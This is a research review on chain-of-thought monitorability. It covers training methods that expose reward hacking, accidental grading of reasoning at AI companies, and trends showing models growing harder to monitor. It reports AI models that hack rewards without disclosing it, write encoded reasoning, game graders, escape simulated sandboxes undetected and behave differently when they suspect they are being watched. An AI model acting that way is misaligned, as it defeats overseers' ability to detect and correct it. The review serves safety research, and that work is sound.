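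Models trained with the mutual-information reward solved fewer problems than the reference models on all three tasks, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The reward also needs tuning. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Python exercises, too low a cap failed to prevent hacking, while too high a cap led the model to write degenerate responses that raised the estimate but often contained no working code, not even a hack. The DeepSeek model's estimates were almost a hundred times smaller than the others', so the researchers had to rescale the reward for it. They judged the settings by hacking and true pass rates, which come from held-out checks. A developer without such checks could compute the reward but would have trouble choosing its size.

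### Telling the model how the reward works

The simplest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the reasoning first. On Lean, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete final output, compared with none of the reference model's. When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy hardly changed, so copying doesn't explain the results. Most of the copies seem to have been drafts. They typically began a little past the middle of the reasoning, and the model sometimes corrected them before answering.

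These models had no information about the reward. Anwar and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with prompts that described the grading. In one prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In a fuller one, they explained the estimate and how a model could exploit it.

| Reward and prompt | Correct answers | Estimate (nats) | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Explicit gaming |
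|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, standard prompt | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Mutual information, brief description | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Mutual information, full description | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task reward, standard prompt | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Task reward, full description | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Repeated answers became far more common when the model was given a description of the reward. The full description had little effect on models trained on the task reward, so the increase with that description came from combining it with the reward. The brief description, which produced the most copying, had no such control.

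Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models could game the reward but mostly don't. Because rollouts are compared within each group, copying the answer into the reasoning raises the reward less than it might seem. An answer that all sixteen rollouts share is predictable from every reasoning text, so it gets no reward. Even so, the estimate was about a quarter higher with the brief description than with the standard prompt. The figures for explicit gaming are also weak evidence that gaming is rare, because they come from a language model that looked for signs of a deliberate attempt to exploit the grading, and a model can repeat its answer without saying why. GPQA may also have been an easy test, since a model that is right 90% of the time gives mostly identical answers within a group and has little to gain from gaming.

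### Private codes and irrelevant information

The estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only this model can interpret counts as fully informative. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the experiment with simple equations, where the model earned extra reward if the judge wrongly predicted that its answer would be wrong. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model five times with the mutual-information reward added. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the judge and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it left out fewer steps than before but sometimes wrote mistakes that did not carry through to its answer. In the fifth, its reasoning became heavily encoded and its accuracy on the equations collapsed, yet this run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information.

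The researchers suggest calculating the estimate with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that the model would get no reward for using a private code. They have not tried this and expect it to make training harder.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Be Monitored* that readable reasoning can also earn the reward without revealing a hack, for example by announcing the program's style. Their alternatives use pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer, and train models to describe what effect it had. This generally improved monitorability, but developers have to know in advance which influences to include.

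In their follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues discourage private codes. They use the mutual-information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training, without a task reward or a judge. A constraint keeps the model's outputs after any given reasoning text close to what they would have been before this stage, which penalises the model for giving old words new meanings. The reward also ignores differences among the most informative reasoning texts in a group, so training focuses on the least informative ones.

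In the Python model that often hacked without revealing it, this method raised the share of hacks that the monitor flagged from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the constraint, the monitor flagged 54.5% of hacks, but false alarms reached 20.1% and fewer programs were correct. A control that rewarded reasoning for its length produced texts as long as the main method's, but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of the hacks, so the improvement came from what the model wrote, not how much. The monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining hacks under the main method.

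### Teaching a model to state what its reward favours

Yan and Hewitt had found that models reason about what is in the prompt while training moves their outputs towards whatever earns reward. Their remedy, *reward description training*, puts the reward in the prompt. It takes two training runs:

1. The developer trains a model on the possibly flawed reward. Every ten steps, the model answers 50 held-out prompts, and the developer saves the responses with their rewards.
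2. A second language model reads responses to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer adds each description to the untrained base model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
4. The developer starts again from the base model. Half the rollouts in each group have the description in their prompt, but the training update treats all of them as responses to the ordinary prompt.

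In the last step, the model learns to produce the reasoning it first wrote when given the description, but from the ordinary prompt. Only half the rollouts get the description, because nearly every rollout that gets it also mentions it. If every rollout in a group mentioned it, the high-reward and low-reward rollouts would not differ in this respect, so comparing them would not favour mentioning it.

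The descriptions were often accurate. One for the length task included the exact word count that responses had to exceed, 1,351. A model trained on such a description for the coding task produced reasoning that included "We need to produce buggy solution".

Across the three tasks and three base models, the share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The main monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for identifying which reward a model was trained on rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The average hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where the rate fell from 100% to 45%. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the average fell from 85% to 83.5%.

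On the coding task, the new reasoning also had more influence on the program, so the stated goal was more than a label the model had learned to attach to its responses. The untrained base models hacked 49 to 67% of the time when they continued from this reasoning, compared with 26 to 36% when they continued from the reasoning of ordinary hacking models.

The main score corrects for hacks that the flawed reward did not cause. Fu and colleagues prove that the corrected score is an upper limit on the share of reward-caused hacks that the monitor catches. In the earlier example, the correction raised the catch rate from 30% to 40%, but the true rate could be as low as 7% if the monitor mostly flagged hacks that would have happened anyway. The upper and lower limits are equal when the control model never hacks, so this uncertainty affects the coding results but not the other two tasks.

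### False alarms and invented flaws

Reward description training also made the monitor flag more rollouts that did not count as hacks. On the coding task, much of this increase comes from the definition of a hack, which excluded programs that failed every test. If a model wrote that it would produce a faulty program and the program then failed every test, the monitor's flag counted as a false alarm, even though the monitor had identified the plan correctly.

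Yan and Hewitt regard the false alarms on control models, which they trained on the true reward, as real errors. The judging task had the most false alarms. Its true reward is highest when the model scores both responses equally, and a typical description stated that an exact tie earns the most "regardless of response quality". The monitor's instructions said the task was to judge the responses fairly, and it flagged models that repeated this description. The flags were arguably correct, because a model that always splits its score evenly without considering quality is not judging fairly, even if human raters happened to like the two responses equally.

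Some descriptions were wrong. For one control model on the coding task, the reward checked whether the program passed all ten tests, but it was described as favouring programs that resembled a reference solution over other valid ones. Training on such a description could teach an honest model to claim a motive unrelated to its reward. The selection step doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether a description raises the base model's reward.

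The method requires neither a true reward nor prior knowledge of the hack, but someone must be able to describe the flaw in a sentence or two. In these experiments, a single flaw applied to every prompt and gave the model no incentive to work honestly. A gap in the tests for only a few prompts would be harder to find from five examples. The second run also roughly doubles the training compute.

It is debatable whether a model that hacks and says so counts as a success. A monitor can block its outputs, which is better than the hacks going unnoticed. But the model has learned the hack about as thoroughly as before, and in experiments by the British AI Security Institute, models that hacked openly misbehaved more on other tests than models that hacked silently. The model's description of the hack may be the most valuable product of the method, because a developer who learns after the first run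 that the reward favours faulty programs can repair the reward. The developer would need the second run only if repair were impossible.

### Filtering out reasoning that comes after the answer

Parekh and Goyal address a different way reasoning can mislead a reader. Models often settle on an answer and then keep writing as if they were still working it out. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model typically moves from tentative guesses to a stable answer abruptly, often in a single step and well before its reasoning ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from a model's activations far earlier than a monitor reading the text could infer it, especially on easy questions.

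Parekh and Goyal identify *performative* reasoning by stopping a model after each step and making it answer. Every step after the first correct answer counts as performative. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it is not penalised for the correction, because it could not have answered correctly until then. If no forced answer is correct, none of the reasoning counts as performative.

Running this test on every training rollout would be slow, so the researchers use its results to train an activation probe on the base model, then freeze both. During GRPO, the frozen base model processes each rollout from the model being trained, and the probe uses the base model's activations to estimate how performative the text is. If the average estimate across the steps reaches a threshold, the trainer sets the rollout's reward and advantage to zero.

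Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the filter removes two of those. The group then has two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The two remaining correct rollouts have an advantage of +1.73, the four wrong ones −0.58, and the filtered ones 0. Without the filter, all four correct rollouts would have had +1. The filter resembles the screening that Wong and colleagues tested, but its probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, so the trained model can lower its score only by changing its text, not its own activations.

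The table gives results for school mathematics (GSM8K), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), calls to software tools (ToolUse) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Redux). The performative share is the share of responses that the probe rates as performative. For ToolUse, it is the average share of planning passages that the probe rates as performative.

| Task | Performative, GRPO | Performative, with filter | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with filter |
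|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The performative share fell clearly only on LiveCodeBench. On GSM8K it fell from 3 responses in 500 to none, and on MMLU-Redux from 8 to 4. The LiveCodeBench accuracies are for the final models. The filtered run reached a higher peak accuracy during training, at 37% compared with 30%. A length penalty shortened the LiveCodeBench responses more than the filter did but raised the performative share to 37.4%, so shorter reasoning isn't enough to remove performative text. Each condition had only one training run, so chance in training could account for some of these differences.

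### Checks against gaming the probe

The same probe filtered the rollouts and measured success, so a model could have learned to lower its probe score without writing less performative text. Parekh and Goyal ran several checks for this. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe's scores, rated 49% of ordinary LiveCodeBench responses as faithful and 73% of those from the filtered model. The researchers also trained a new probe on the filtered model's activations, and it measured almost the same reduction as the original, from 29.0% to 6.9%.

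In another check, they repeated the forced-answer test on new LiveCodeBench responses and compared the resulting labels with the original probe's scores. The probe separated performative responses from the others perfectly before, during and after training. This is evidence against evasion. Oddly, though, the probe did better here than on its original held-out data, where its AUROC was 0.928.

A comparison of paired responses was less convincing. A judge that wasn't told which model wrote which response rated the ordinary model's response as more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs and 71% of GSM8K pairs. The probe had measured a large change on LiveCodeBench and almost none on GSM8K, so the judge and the probe seem to measure partly different things.

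None of these tasks contained a known reward hack, and the forced-answer labels require correct answers, so we don't know how the filter would affect a model that hard-codes. Zhou and Tao's results suggest caution, since some of their models learned to write generic planning text first and commit to the hack later. Parekh and Goyal also point out that their definition concerns only when an answer becomes available, not whether the earlier steps caused the answer or reveal everything that influenced it. A probe with a badly chosen target could also filter out text that a developer wants to keep, such as expressions of uncertainty.

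### Less misbehaviour or more visible misbehaviour

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can make reasoning more informative. In *revelation*, the model keeps its behaviour and begins to disclose it. In *replacement*, the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. Their objective doesn't favour either, and which one happens depends on what the starting model already does and how easily training can reach it.

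When the researchers combined the mutual-information reward with a judge, it worked mainly by getting the model to replace hacks with honest solutions. The model gave up most of its hacks on tasks where it could find such solutions. Reward description training works almost entirely by getting the model to reveal its hacks. Probe-filtered training removes text that adds nothing to the answer, which might make the rest easier to monitor, but no one has shown that this training reduces or exposes hacking.

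A count of undetected hacks would not show this difference. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the average figures imply about 71 unflagged hacks per 100 rollouts before reward description training and about 12 after it. Anwar and colleagues' Python runs with the mutual-information reward also had at most 12 unflagged hacks per 100 rollouts, because only 12 in 100 were hacks at all. Their model wrote correct programs 71% of the time. Yan and Hewitt's model still hacked on 79 rollouts in 100 after training, so a developer who blocked every flagged output would have few usable outputs left. Penalising flagged outputs during training would not solve this, because GRPO would then favour hacks without the admission that the model had just learned to make.

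## Reasoning graded by accident at AI companies, and what it means for monitoring

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided whether a judge would read the reasoning, and they knew in which runs it had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic have each found that graders saw the reasoning of models the companies later released, usually because of a technical mistake.

In an accident of this kind, the grader scores the output with the reasoning in view, and the reasoning may influence the score in ways that nobody chose. A language model grader might mark an answer down because the reasoning sounds unsure or mentions a shortcut. The reward contains no explicit penalty, so the developer can't look up a penalty weight λ and has to measure how strong the pressure was and what it favoured.

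### OpenAI's affected graders

OpenAI described its case in a May 2026 post. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, saw an early draft, and OpenAI then added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning text. When staff used it to scan earlier training runs, they found that some of the language models grading rollouts had access to the reasoning. The models trained with these graders included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of rollouts, though the reviewer couldn't tell how much of the reinforcement learning that percentage covers.

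OpenAI then checked whether the accidental grading had done harm. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

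OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the pressure did not change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

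### Why a fifth of the concern remains

The comparison of graders has limited precision. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of verdicts, the comparison could miss it.

Training runs are so large that even one per cent of 1.5% of one can be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case up to 1.5 billion could have come from rollouts where the reasoning changed the grade. That is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of damage to monitorability has used, and on a more capable model. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

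This estimate assumes that training changes the reasoning in proportion to the reasoning's effect on the reward. If the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variation in reward (measured by standard deviation), training on all the rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as training on a ten-thousandth of them with a grader that scored only the reasoning. GRPO can break this proportionality because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tiny deduction in an otherwise uniform group counts as much as a large one. Other small fluctuations in a language model's grades would often mask such a deduction, so this is more a reason to doubt the estimate than evidence of harm.

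The monitorability score may also miss the change that matters most. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and a grader that marks down only those. By the end of training the model no longer mentions the goal, but the rest of its reasoning is the same and so is its score. The grading would have touched about 15 rollouts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which corresponds to 1% of the affected rollouts.)

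OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they think this scenario is unlikely, but couldn't share why. They may have read enough rollouts to notice such remarks if they appeared in one in a thousand. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed remarks of this general kind.

A model like the one in the scenario might still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it attempted one, so a monitor could catch it. But developers would lose earlier evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Without that evidence, the model might do subtle harm when it doesn't need to write down its reasons, and later models trained on its outputs could acquire the same problem. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle the matter, because a model might learn to sound more confident much faster or slower than it learns to drop a rare admission. The reviewer would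 like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the worrying one.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds the post very reasonable for a reader who assumes the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's incidents

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three such cases from Anthropic's risk reports and system cards (documents companies publish about a model's tests and risks).

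| Models | Cause | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A technical error that went unnoticed for a long time | About 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | An earlier technical error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Opus 4 | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on reasoning | Not given |

The 8% is the share of episodes in which the reward function had access to the reasoning. The reasoning may have changed the reward in fewer of them. A program that receives the whole rollout but only runs the code at the end wouldn't be affected by the reasoning, but a language model might be. So we can't conclude that Anthropic's models were under five times as much pressure as GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reader's comment under the article quotes a passage, apparently Anthropic's, that says the error occurred in operating a computer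 through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Any effect of the pressure might be concentrated in tasks like these.

Redwood Research's main criticism is that Anthropic, having already found one error in Opus 4.6, should have changed its development process so that reasoning could not reach the reward again. The larger error affected the same model and, later, Mythos Preview. According to Redwood, one person should have been able to notice it in the earlier models with a few hours' work, and a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check on new environments. Redwood suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the errors arose because many teams built environments and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

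The researchers credit Anthropic for disclosing the incidents and point out that the company relied little on reasoning text in its safety argument for Mythos Preview, so preserving monitorability was not one of its top priorities. They don't treat the errors as typical of its safety work. They do worry that if a company can't be sure it kept reasoning out of the reward, its other safety measurements may have similar faults. They also worry that such mistakes could become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work.

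Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of training, but that accidentally grading the reasoning is not the main cause. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, so training on the output also changes the reasoning. Early training on example reasoning in which a model visibly skips steps could have a similar effect.

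The same article, published before OpenAI's disclosure, praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Outside specialists had seen OpenAI's models write frankly about misbehaving, but they could not tell from this that some of the company's graders had been reading the reasoning. This fits OpenAI's finding that the effect was small, but it also means outsiders depend on the companies to find and report these errors.

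### Why the incidents leave the question of cause open

To know what accidental grading did to a model, researchers would need to compare it with a copy trained the same way, except that no grader saw its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues had such copies of their small models. OpenAI repeated a training run for GPT-5.4 Instant, which produced something close to such a copy, but the reported comparison covers only the monitorability score. Redwood describes no such copy of GPT-5.4 Thinking or the Claude models.

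Comparing a model with itself earlier in the same run is a weaker test, since much else changes during training. The score could stay flat because a drop caused by the affected grader was offset by the kind of early gain that Xiong and colleagues found in ordinary training. Comparing model generations is weaker still, because the newer model may have a different design, stronger pretraining and different training data.

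Rare changes are hard to detect even with a perfect second copy. If a model makes a certain remark in one rollout in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To show that the remark had disappeared, they would need several times as many rollouts, from prompts that would normally produce it, and they would have to know what to look for.

The pressure was also much weaker than in the experiments. In Anwar and colleagues' Python runs, the judge read every rollout and its verdict counted for more than the tests. OpenAI's graders read the reasoning in 1.5% of rollouts and hardly changed the scores. A null result under these conditions doesn't contradict the finding that a strong, deliberate penalty leads to obfuscation. Developers also can't use it to set a safe level of pressure, because nobody outside the companies knows how much pressure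 the reasoning received in total.

### The newest models

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI have tracked the properties on which monitoring depends in tests of frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to cover monitors that read actions as well as those that read reasoning, so the figures below concern both.

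According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with a broader set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. It could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour, and the range is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

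A judge's penalty works best against hacks that a model has to plan in writing. A model that can internally do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes can probably also plan fairly elaborate hacks that way, although skill at mathematics is only a rough guide to that. Such a model also has less need to write down anything a monitor could use, even if its developer never grades reasoning.

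The second trend is in how well models control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing but kept failing. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one open model, it fell more than tenfold during training.

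Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra's control was "substantially higher" than its predecessors', according to Davies and Bearman. Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the best-performing prompt, while Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, but still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 reports no figures from it on how often models omit content in ordinary use.

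A single score for how well a model controls its reasoning can mislead, because skill at leaving things out doesn't rise with the other skills. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models and found that those good at adding material to their reasoning also tended to be good at changing its style, with an average correlation of 0.61 among these tasks. Skill at omission had an average correlation of −0.29 with them. Models that were better at adding and restyling were mostly easier to monitor, whereas skill at omission often went with lower monitorability. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore want developers to report omission separately. A judge that lowers the score for an admission also rewards omission, so a low overall control score gives little reassurance about a model trained that way. GRPO can select for omission even in a model that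 couldn't omit anything on request.

Companies' own tests of monitoring have also become less favourable. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI measured this by the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches when it sees only the inputs and the reasoning, both in ordinary conditions and when the model had an incentive to evade the monitor. The Stack reported that UK AISI's independent review, published with the system card, also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but still called its reasoning legible and informative.

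The cause of Astra's decline is in dispute. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which would let it do more reasoning internally before it writes each word. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models rather than architecture. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle is consistent with his view, as it linked better pretraining to a greater ability to work without written reasoning. TNW (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who called Astra's ability to solve competition problems in its head "extremely concerning", and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who feared that "confused reporting" could start a race into unmonitorability. Neither explanation for the decline involves a judge's penalty, so a developer who blamed every loss of monitorability on grading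 would miss other possible causes.

Monitors that read only actions can't fully replace monitors that read reasoning. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer the institute didn't name, did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all its runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

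Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor is present. A monitorability score from such a test might therefore be higher or lower than it would be in ordinary use.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. In May 2026, when the institute published a report on how oversight might erode, Taylor gave the personal view that current oversight was "pretty decent" and "not great, not terrible".

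### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

The simplest policy is never to let reasoning text affect the reward. This removes the pressure that produced obfuscation in the controlled experiments, and developers lose little by it where tests or other checks of the output already work. OpenAI has publicly committed not to directly optimise the reasoning of its frontier models.

The policy gives up the possible benefits that Korbak and colleagues saw in grading reasoning. Training against Wong and colleagues' redesigned monitors reduced hacking, though those monitors read outputs and activations. A developer with no usable check on the output might reasonably accept less informative reasoning in exchange for better behaviour, but couldn't tell whether behaviour had improved.

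Keeping graders away from the reasoning isn't enough to keep it informative either. Redwood Research names two other ways it can become uninformative. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so the new models may learn to leave out whatever the earlier ones had learned to leave out. Rewards for the output can also change the reasoning. The reviewer thinks either of these could plausibly have mattered more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Yan and Hewitt's models support this warning, since they hacked without disclosing it in their reasoning even though no judge had read that reasoning.

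This supports doing more without weakening the case for the policy. If ordinary training already makes reasoning less informative, a developer has good reason not to add a direct incentive. The policy also makes later tests easier to interpret, because researchers who find that a model hacks without saying so in its reasoning can rule out a direct incentive as the explanation.

However, making a commitment does not ensure that a company keeps it. In March 2026, OpenAI restated its commitment in the post on controllability and announced that it would publish control scores for new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's graders had been reading the reasoning of several models, including that one.

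### Reserving a monitor

A developer can also keep one monitor's scores out of training. No training step then rewards the model for lowering that monitor's score, so a fall in the score is better evidence that behaviour has changed. As a compromise, the developer can train against one judge and measure the result with another.

The compromise works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, but Wong and colleagues' judges made largely the same ones. A reserved monitor is more useful if it uses different information from the other monitor, as held-out tests of the output do.

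Developers can also put pressure on a reserved monitor without noticing. Redwood Research gives the example of staff selecting against the reward hacking they observe, which may leave a model that misbehaves in less noticeable ways. Similarly, if staff discard every version of a model that a reserved monitor flags and release the first that it passes, they are selecting for a low score. The pressure from a handful of such choices is tiny compared with thousands of GRPO steps, but it grows each time they use the monitor. A record of each use, and of what they changed as a result, would at least let them judge how independent the monitor still is.

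Keeping a monitor out of training also has a drawback, because a developer may want to reserve its best monitor, which would also have been the hardest to fool in training. A reserved monitor can only catch misbehaviour if it is running. Davies and Bearman recount OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitor had been running.

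### Detecting accidental grading

The accidents at both companies went unnoticed through entire training runs, but software can find accidents of this kind. Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning text, the reader has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one. At 1.5%, the chance is 78%. At 0.01%, the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6 error, it is only 1%, and the reader would need about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. A program can easily search that many inputs if it can recognise reasoning text.

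Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning in a sample of rollouts, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the reward changes. This finds leaks that a search would miss, such as when one program summarises the reasoning and passes the summary to the grader. Language-model graders give slightly different scores each time, so the test has to separate the effect of the reasoning from that variation. Suppose a grader's verdict changes 3% of the time even when the reasoning stays the same. To detect an increase to 4% with 80% probability, a developer needs about 5,300 comparisons with the reasoning changed and another 5,300 with it unchanged. Detecting an increase to 3.1% takes about 460,000 of each.

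Measuring a small effect therefore requires far more resources than finding out whether the grader had access. A sensible check would stop a run whenever reasoning reaches a grader that should not have it, regardless of the apparent effect on the scores. OpenAI's detection system may be intended to do this, and the reviewer hopes it will prevent similar accidents there.

I can see little case against building such a check, apart from the false confidence it may create.

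It detects only reasoning text in the reward, so it can't detect the effects of fine-tuning on older models' outputs or of rewards for the output. It also has to run on every new training environment before use, and again near the end of training, when Redwood suspects that even a few affected samples could matter.

### Disclosing what was graded

Outsiders can interpret a monitorability score much better if they know whether the reward ever depended on the reasoning. A useful disclosure would cover the share of rollouts in which a grader saw the reasoning, how much this changed the rewards, when in training it happened, and which tasks it affected. Redwood Research proposes measuring the change in rewards as the average difference between rewards when the grader can and cannot see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

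Davies and Bearman considered a disclosure of this kind and decided against making it a priority. They rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. "Optimization pressure on CoT" received 5 for informativeness, as the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but only 1 for external verifiability, because outsiders would have to take the developer's word. It scored 12 out of 25 overall, compared with 22 for giving outside parties access to the reasoning text. The ratings are the judgement of two people, with advice from about ten other researchers, so small differences in score mean little.

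Instead, they recommend disclosures that track the state of a model's reasoning, one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The last column of the table covers whether each disclosure would reveal damage from a grader that had read the reasoning.

| Condition | Recommended disclosure | Would it reveal damage from grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text exists, and complex tasks require it | Access to raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders | Not directly, but it lets outsiders run their own tests |
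| People can read it | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 | Probably not. Anwar and colleagues' penalised Python models scored 4.00 |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | Several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after training | Possibly, if a test covers the behaviour that the grader discouraged |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Yes for common behaviour, but rare omissions could escape it |
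| Reasoning adds something to monitoring actions | Monitoring results with actions alone, reasoning alone and both | Only in part, since the benefit also shrinks when action monitors improve |

Davies and Bearman audited public documents up to mid-October 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully reported one of five items, the benefit of reasoning over actions alone. All three companies reported the other four only in part. Their definitions and tests differ, so a reader can't rank the companies by their scores.

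These disclosures would show that monitorability had fallen but not why, so a developer's account of what it graded is useful even if outsiders can't fully verify it. Companies have sometimes published such accounts after grading reasoning by accident, and a reviewer can get a vague account improved, as Redwood did with OpenAI. Outside evaluators working within a company could also inspect the inputs to its graders without making them public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had access to raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms.

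The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers create and publish standard tests of monitorability, and treats monitoring of reasoning as one safeguard among several. Redwood Research (2026) wants companies to report externally verified information on how much reasoning their models' architectures allow outside the text.

Disclosing bad news can hurt a company. OpenAI's report on Astra drew criticism from the press and a US senator, while a company that tested less would have had less to report. Davies and Bearman hope that the prospect of such criticism will encourage developers to preserve monitorability, but they concede that OpenAI released Astra anyway. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" but did not explain how it would define that limit.
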